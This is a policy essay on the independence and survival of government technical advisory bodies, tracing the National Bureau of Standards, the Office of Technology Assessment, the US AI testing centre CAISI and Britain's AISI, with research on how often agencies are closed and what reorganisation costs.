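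The affair still hurt the bureau. A second committee reviewed its whole programme, and according to NIST's history, the affair was part of the reason 2,000 of its people moved to new military laboratories. The bureau also lost some control over its own results. The cover of its *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated 16 April, states that only the Commerce Department may release it to the public. Of the four tests for a technical body, the bureau did very well on the ability to check a firm's claim, but it had trouble publishing its finding and never got AD-X2 off the market.

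### An office that answered to both parties

Astin's bureau worked for the executive branch. In the early 1970s, members of Congress wanted their own technical advice, after voting on a supersonic airliner and missile defences with figures from the departments that favoured those projects. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, considers this wish for independence the main reason Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972.

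The board of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the two parties. By the early 1990s, OTA had about 200 staff and a budget of about $22 million, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on its own operations.

A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began when a congressional committee requested it and OTA's board approved it. The staff recruited a panel of outside experts and interested parties, usually including people who disagreed with one another. The panel advised the staff but did not have to endorse the text, and other outsiders reviewed the drafts. The report described several policy options for Congress and their likely effects, but did not recommend one. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* counts nearly 800 reports and notes that OTA released them to Congress and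 the public at the same time. A committee chairman who disliked the findings therefore could not quietly withhold them from the public.

### The missile defence studies

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. The following year OTA published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote to be the basis of national policy. The Pentagon's missile defence office said the paper contained serious errors and wanted OTA to withdraw it. OTA asked outside experts to look at the paper again and stood by it.

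Two longer studies followed in 1985. Another, in 1988, examined the software, which would have to track thousands of objects and direct weapons at them within minutes. Nobody could test it under the conditions of a real attack, and OTA warned of a significant chance that it would fail catastrophically in its first use. OTA had finished a classified version of the study in 1987 and, after a security review, published it with some text removed.

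The Pentagon had much more money and many more engineers than the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but it could not dismiss OTA's director or stop its reports, because OTA belonged to Congress. OTA's missile defence studies gave members of Congress who doubted the programme some technical arguments from outside the programme's own office, though they did not end the programme.

### The critics and Bimber's answer

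OTA's critics said that it was slow, duplicated other people's work and leaned to the left. The complaint about speed was the strongest, because a full assessment often took eighteen months or two years, and Congress might have voted by then.

Kunkle shows that the complaint about duplication was older than OTA. Congress already had the General Accounting Office, whose audits mostly examined how federal programmes had spent their money, and the Congressional Research Service, which answered members' questions, usually by summarising what others already knew. It could also commission studies from the National Academy of Sciences. But neither the Accounting Office nor the Research Service regularly spent a year working out what a new technology might do.

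Half of OTA's board was Republican, but some Republicans had suspected the office of partisanship since the 1970s, when they thought it served the ambitions of Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman. Some conservatives saw the missile defence studies as confirmation, though a report can find against a Republican president's favourite programme without being partisan.

The political scientist Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that whether experts who work for politicians take sides depends on whom they work for, contrary to the common belief that they inevitably do. An adviser in the executive branch serves one boss and gains influence by helping that boss win. OTA served members of both parties in both chambers, and the people it annoyed this year might control its budget after the next election. Its safest course was to be of some use to all of them, and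 mixed panels and lists of options helped it do that.

This theory explains OTA's neutrality without assuming that its staff were unusually virtuous. A government that wants neutral advice should therefore consider who can reward and punish its advisers, as well as whom it hires. The theory is less useful for working out how to keep such an office open. OTA was mildly useful to a great many members of Congress but essential to hardly any.

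### The end of OTA

In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to shrink government, starting with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the public had barely heard of, was easier to close than a cabinet department. Republican congressman Amo Houghton led a bipartisan effort to save it, but failed, and OTA closed on 30 September 1995. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) describes an agency still working hard in its last weeks and widely known for impartial advice.

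Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. The office still exists in statute but has no money (Graves and Schuman, *Fact Sheet*, 2019). The law did not protect OTA from Congress, which could shut it down by withholding its funding.

Congress did not directly replace the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2002 the General Accounting Office, later renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), began piloting technology assessments, and in 2019 it set up a science and technology team. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) compares expanding that team, reviving OTA, and doing both, and recommends doing both. The GAO is far larger than OTA was, and its greatest advantage may be that it is much harder to close. The paper also calls for giving the GAO's technology team more autonomy, since assessing a technology that barely exists is very different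 from auditing an agency's accounts.

### Tracing the halt at CAISSI

The National Bureau of Standards is now NIST, and CAISI is part of it. In 2024, under its original name, the centre published the results of tests it ran with AISI on new Anthropic and OpenAI models. It later published evaluations of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, including one on 1 May 2026.

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar, citing unnamed sources, reported in the Wall Street Journal that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Several later accounts repeat his article, which can make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. Budd (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd to two White House officials, cites it as the source for the pause. Khanna (2026), a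 letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the commerce secretary, cites it for the pause along with other press reports.

The Journal, as relayed by Gizmodo, reported that the pause was to last while the government carried out the president's June order on testing AI models. Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. The article also described a dispute over responsibilities, since some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

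The Associated Press overstated the case in November when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (2026) on 8 July, a month after the reported order, and put its findings on NIST's website. It judged the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of another Chinese model, came out later that month. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure the extra ability an AI system gives its user.

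Both July assessments examined Chinese models. Khanna complained that even these evaluations had stopped covering propaganda and censorship, which the centre was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan. If the halt applies mainly to American models, the public can read about the weaknesses of Chinese models while the leading American companies decide what to disclose about their own. That would suit those companies, although nothing in the reporting shows that they asked for it.

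Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. But AISI published how often the Astra models succeeded on its Zero Energy range without giving usable instructions, and OTA produced both a secret and a public version of its missile defence study. A pause on all reports therefore goes further than the stated danger requires. Budd, who supported a larger role for the National Security Agency, asked only that the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

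### Closer to the president

Two months before the reported halt, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed in October. The report also described the plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the president's decisions on AI. ABC News's November account of the informal reporting line came from separate anonymous sources.

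The argument for closeness is stronger than its critics sometimes admit, because the centre had little influence from a distance. The June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models is an example. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier and that its director was briefed on the technology's capabilities. It also reports that the decision came out of a struggle between the president's advisers in which the tests counted for little. Nobody in government or at the AI companies has to listen to the centre. Specialists who work close to the decision-makers have a better chance of being heard, and a president who relies on them may give them more money.

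But the move would also put them in the position Bimber describes, serving a single master who gains more from some answers than from others. One of their new superiors would be Cairncross, who had helped to stop the reports. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that his office also declined to hand over key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework. The refusal came after a lawsuit and a September agreement over the records between the government and a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project.

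No one has shown that the White House has altered the centre's findings to please the technology industry, as some critics fear it might. But outsiders would have trouble noticing a softened finding unless they had seen the original.

### Which protections mattered

| | Bureau of Standards, 1953 | OTA, 1995 | CAISSI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside allies | Physicists, the press and the Academy | Members of both parties | Members of both parties, and OpenAI |
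| Release of findings | The Commerce Department could restrict it | To Congress and the public together | White House officials could halt it |
| Director's term | Not fixed | Six years, unless the board removed the director | Not fixed |
| Money | Congress, the armed forces and other agencies | Congress alone | Mainly Congress |
| Outcome | Director kept, 2,000 staff moved | Closed | Still testing, but publishing less |

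All three bodies had allies. Astin's allies were more effective because his staff could support them by threatening to resign, and the armed forces needed that staff. OTA's supporters could only praise it. CAISSI's few dozen specialists could also threaten to resign, but AI companies would gladly hire them and the White House could use the National Security Agency's testers instead. OpenAI's support for a bigger CAISSI budget is welcome but slightly awkward, because CAISSI tests OpenAI's models.

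A fixed term would have helped Astin, who had no legal protection when Weeks asked for his resignation. It might also have helped the director whom the White House removed from CAISSI in April after four days. A fixed term made no difference at OTA, because Congress closed the whole office.

The right to publish did the most to protect the findings. Reagan's Pentagon could attack Carter's paper but could not suppress it. Publishing also makes enemies, however, so the body needs funding that those enemies do not control. Most of the bureau's money in the early 1950s came from the armed forces and other agencies that wanted its work, so Weeks could not have cut off its funding on his own. But this reliance on outside funding also made it easy to move 2,000 people to military laboratories.

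On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise the centre's authorised funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency. Some legislators have considered other departments because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. Weeks had similar priorities when he ran it.

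To bring back the centre's reports, Congress could require it to publish a summary of each evaluation within a set time, unless a named official explains in writing to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees which parts must stay secret. Moving the centre or increasing its budget would not bring the reports back. Under this requirement, the White House could still withhold the details of an attack, but it would have to justify each omission to people who do not work for the president.

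## Reorganisation and closure

Studies of American federal agencies differ widely on how many survive, although political scientists long assumed that government agencies were more or less permanent. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the federal organisations of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of the original 175, about 15%, had disappeared. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, or 59%, had ended by 1997.

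### Why the two counts disagree

Kaufman's method missed many of the agencies that died young. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1945, for example, appears on neither of his lists. He also looked only at executive departments. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) points out that Kaufman readily admitted this bias, and that many of the organisations he studied performed the oldest functions of the state, which governments rarely give up.

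Lewis followed each agency year by year, using an official manual that lists closures. He counted an agency as closed if it vanished along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He counted it as continuing if the government only renamed it or moved it whole into another department. Other agencies usually carried on the work of those that closed. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining functions.

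The results are easier to compare as a yearly risk of closure, *h*. If the risk stays the same, the share of agencies still alive after *t* years is

(1 − *h*)ᵗ

Kaufman's figures imply that an agency's risk of closure is about 0.3% a year. Lewis's figures imply a risk of nearly 4%, with 251 closures over about 6,500 combined years of operation. If the risk were 5% a year, about 60% of agencies would survive ten years (0.95¹⁰).

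In the simplified version of Gailmard and Patty's model, an official needs a 60% chance of keeping the job for learning it to be worthwhile. If the learning takes ten years to pay off, a 5% annual risk of closure reduces that chance to about 60%, even if no minister ever dismisses or moves anyone.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians end an agency only after they have learned what it does. A very young agency is therefore fairly safe. The risk of closure then rises, and falls again for agencies that survive this period. Their model also predicts fewer closures when the government is short of money, because closing an agency is expensive.

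### What helps an agency survive

Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. The risk of closure was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created, and it roughly doubled when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. An agency's size, which Lewis measured by whether it had its own line in the budget, made no clear difference.

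Applied to the 5% example, these differences add up over time:

| Type of agency | Yearly risk | Alive after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 2.5% | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Created by executive action | 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| Created by executive action, with an unfriendly president throughout | 8.35% | 65% | 42% | 17% |

Lewis gives the example of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research office. Some members of Congress disliked the cotton price forecasts it had published, and its survey of a Mississippi community had angered Southern conservatives. When the Eisenhower administration arrived in 1953, the agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and divided its work between two other services.

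Boin and colleagues tested Lewis's findings on 63 bodies that Franklin Roosevelt's government created between 1933 and 1936. Only 16 still existed in 2007. In this group, creation by law had no significant effect on survival. Closeness to the president lowered a body's risk of closure for about its first four years and raised it afterwards. Independence from other agencies raised the risk for about the first five and a half years and then lowered it. Democrats had created all 63 bodies and also closed 83% of those that did not survive, so the party that creates a body may also be the one that closes it.

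Evidence from 63 bodies in one unusual period cannot overturn Lewis's larger study, but it weakens the case that statutes protect agencies. Legislators probably also pass laws for the agencies they care about most, and those agencies might have lasted longer even without a statute.

Neither study estimates how likely a body like AISI is to be reorganised or closed. Lewis excluded research institutions and purely advisory bodies, and a safety institute has features of both.

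### What a reorganisation costs

*Creating and dismantling government departments*, a 2019 report by the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies Whitehall, puts the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, including office space and compatible computer systems. Lost productivity costs up to £34 million more, although *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019) gives £34 million as the total, including £19 million for lost productivity.

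Dunton, a journalist at Civil Service World, gives the assumptions behind the productivity figure: a fifth of the staff work 20% less productively for ten months. That is

0.2 × 0.2 × 10/12 ≈ 3.3%

of a year's pay bill. A department that spends £300 million a year on staff would lose £10 million. To lose £34 million it would have to spend about £1 billion on staff, so the higher figure fits only the largest departments. Some mergers cost far more than any of this. The institute estimated that creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 cost over £170 million.

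These figures are rough because Whitehall keeps few records of what its reorganisations cost or achieve. The Treasury provides no extra money for them, so the Institute for Government (2019) complains that officials spend their time looking for fairly small sums when they could be working on the problem the department was set up to solve.

Ian Watmore had four days' notice in 2007 to create a Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills. He recalls in *A word on 'machinery of government' changes* that on its first day the department had a £20 billion budget, five ministers and good policy officials, but "absolutely nothing else" to support them. The government merged it into another department two years later. Hallsworth, White and Halpern quote Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, as saying that the "frictional cost" of changing departments very often exceeded the benefit.

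Prime ministers keep reorganising departments partly for reasons unrelated to administration. The Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010) notes that reorganisations let them reorder the cabinet, reward allies and show voters new priorities. The institute accepts that some changes are worthwhile because they can force a neglected issue onto the agenda or deal with a poorly performing department.

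### How expertise leaks out

A technical body can lose experienced staff when it is reorganised. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved two of its science agencies from Washington to Kansas City. One was the Economic Research Service, which does much of the work that the Bureau of Agricultural Economics once did. Most of the employees who had to move left instead. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that both agencies had largely rebuilt their numbers within about two years, but mostly with much less experienced people. Putting a team under a different minister is much less disruptive than moving it a thousand miles, but it also gives people who were already thinking of leaving a reason to go.

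Staff who stay lose some of their contacts. An AI tester may know which official can arrange a secret briefing, approve a computing contract or call a developer's head of security. If half of those officials now work for other ministers, the tester has to find the right people again, and those people may have different priorities.

Reorganisation also makes records harder to use, because a new department inherits files whose order only the old staff understood. The new staff can usually find earlier decisions, but they have more trouble finding out why an idea was rejected, so they may try it again. In a warning quoted in Civil Service World's *Beef up select committees to prevent "disruptive" Whitehall rejigs*, the Institute for Government said that its cost estimates did not include this "potential loss of institutional memory".

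Closing an agency does much less damage if its staff and work move together to another agency. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in 1995 by denying it funding, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months. Congress also abolished the National Biological Service that year, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey.

### South Korea's science ministry

South Korea founded its Ministry of Science and Technology in 1967 and kept the name for 41 years. Presidents have since merged, split and renamed the ministry.

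| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Roh Moo-hyun | The science minister also became a deputy prime minister |
| 2008 | Lee Myung-bak | The ministry merged with the education ministry, and four other bodies divided up the information ministry's work |
| 2013 | Park Geun-hye | Science left education and joined information technology in a Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning |
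| 2017 | Moon Jae-in | The ministry became the Ministry of Science and ICT |
| 2025 | Lee Jae-myung | The science minister became a deputy prime minister again |

All this happened even though the Government Organization Act lists South Korea's ministries, so a president needs the National Assembly's agreement to change them. In 2008 the opposition used this power to save the unification ministry, which Lee wanted to abolish, but it let him abolish the science ministry. In 2013 a dispute over who would regulate broadcasting held up the new science ministry until 22 March, almost a month after Park took office. The law could delay a president and force a compromise, but it could not keep a ministry in place for long.

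The merger with education was unpopular among scientists, who complained that schools and university entrance exams took up the minister's time. Many people in the technology industry also blamed the loss of the information ministry for South Korea's late start in smartphones. This second complaint is doubtful, because from 2005 the old ministry had required mobile phones to include a South Korean software platform called WIPI, which helped to keep the iPhone out of the country. The new communications commission ended the requirement in 2009, and it may be easier for a new body to drop a bad rule than for the body that wrote it.

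Despite these changes, South Korean research spending by government and industry together rose from about 3% of GDP in 2008 to about 5% in 2022. ETRI, the institute that developed the digital telephone exchange, kept working under one ministry after another. In 2024, the government cut its research budget by about 15%, even though the science ministry had kept the same name for seven years. Laboratories with their own staff and identity can apparently survive repeated reorganisation of the ministries above them, but a stable ministry does not guarantee their funding.

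### Britain breaks up its technology department

Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. At the time, The Independent quoted the Institute for Government's warning that a new department would not run at full capacity "for months, if not years". Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on 22 July 2026, in his first week as prime minister. If DSIT took ten months to settle down, that was about a quarter of the time it existed.

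Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) divides its work among three departments:

- AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI go to the Cabinet Office;
- science and innovation go to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade;
- telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service (GDS) go to the culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

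The government said that "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy" and should be part of the departments where they can have the most effect. This argument is reasonable, because a single technology ministry can give other ministers an excuse to leave the subject to someone else, and the business department already works with the firms that are supposed to use new research.

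But the new arrangement separates some jobs that belong together. The Cabinet Office now leads on AI in the civil service, while GDS, which helps build the services where departments would use AI, belongs to the culture department. GDS has had three parent departments since 2024.

*Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (Ingham, 2026) reports that technology leaders objected before the decision was official. A writer in Civil Service World's *Digital disruption* (2026) called the abolition "baffling" for anyone trying to modernise public services. Chi Onwurah of the Commons science committee warned in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026) that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity for it. But *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes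 experts as divided, and a former ministerial adviser said in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026) that the government seemed to want a "fresh start" on science funding. DSIT was halfway through major reforms to that funding when it closed.

The uncertainty lasted for weeks. In early August, Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee was asking for details of the plans for science. Onwurah said on 6 August that ministers had still not confirmed press reports about which teams would go where, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists a letter from three ministers about the changes, dated 8 September, nearly seven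 weeks after the announcement.

Closing DSIT also weakened Parliament's own expertise. Onwurah's committee went back to formally overseeing only the Government Office for Science (Research Agenda, *Science committee to go back to its old remit*, 2026). Its members had spent three years learning about DSIT's work, but other committees now have the main responsibility for overseeing the departments that do it.

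Keir Starmer had expanded DSIT, and his successor, Burnham, is also from the Labour Party, so a study that looked only at changes of party would have missed the danger to DSIT. Heath, by contrast, waited four months after his election before merging Mintech into a larger department.

### Whether AISI has moved

The fact sheet of 22 July said that AISI "will move" to the Cabinet Office but gave no date. AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent department after the announcement. By 23 September the Cabinet Office was announcing appointments at the institute, so the move seems to have happened in practice. No statute places AISI in a particular department, so the prime minister could move it without a change in the law.

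AISI moved as a unit, which should have protected most of its working relationships. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons, and Adam Beaumont was only ever an interim director, so neither departure should count as a loss caused by the reorganisation. The effect on less senior staff will take longer to appear.

The institute is now closer to the prime minister, which helps to explain how quickly its November letter reached him. The move also takes it out of a department that promoted the AI industry, but the separation is incomplete because the new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is supposed to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth, and Leung works for both bodies. If the pattern among Roosevelt's agencies holds in Britain, being close to the prime minister will help AISI for a while, then leave it vulnerable when one with other priorities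 takes office.

### The American bill

The US Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under Lewis's rules, it has been the same agency throughout. But *Organizational Demography*, an article on how scholars count the births and deaths of public bodies, treats even a change of name as a significant act of political control. That seems right here, since the first renaming removed the word "safety" and the second adopted the president's preferred term for advanced AI.

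In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would add a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. At $250,000 per employee, $20 million would pay for 80 people and $100 million for 400, before any spending on computers. Obernolte also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures.

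The bill is not known to have advanced beyond committee approval. It still needs to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president, and it will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte is also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would combine a permanent centre with federal rules overriding many state AI laws. That draft might attract legislators who care little about the centre, but it could also fail over the states' powers, which would leave the centre without a statute because of a dispute unrelated to testing.

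### Proposals for AISI

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised legislation to make developers' testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Two years later, neither has happened. The Commons business committee's proposal for legal powers of access and a power to stop a release would give AISI more authority, but a minister could still close the institute and give those powers to another team.

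South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, says that the science minister may operate an AI safety institute. This gives the country's existing institute, which opened at ETRI in 2024, a clear legal basis, but the word "may" lets a later minister stop running it.

### Durable, or merely hard to fix

Boin and colleagues warn against trying to make an agency safe from every future government. An agency that nobody can threaten to close has less reason to adapt, and voters who choose a new government expect it to be able to change things. A statute can also preserve a mistake. The AEC's dual mandate lasted twenty years and took an act of Congress to end. Obernolte's bill could do the same on a smaller scale, because its sponsor wants to remove its staff cap, which would be much harder to change once it was law.

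The risk is greater in AI than in most fields, since AISI's hardest cyber test became too easy the day its results came out. A law that listed the tests an institute must run would be out of date within a year. A safer law would set out what should change slowly, such as the institute's purpose, its right to publish and the grounds for dismissing its director. The director could then decide what to test, and ministers could adjust pay and staff numbers without a new act.

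Some legislators may want a sunset clause, which ends a body on a fixed date unless they renew it. Such clauses had no significant effect on how long Roosevelt's agencies lasted, and some agencies outlived their deadlines. Every new recruit would also know when the job might end. Legislators could instead require a review every few years, with the institute continuing unless Parliament or Congress votes otherwise. This would give them the same chance to correct a bad design without making the institute's best staff look for other work as each renewal date approached.
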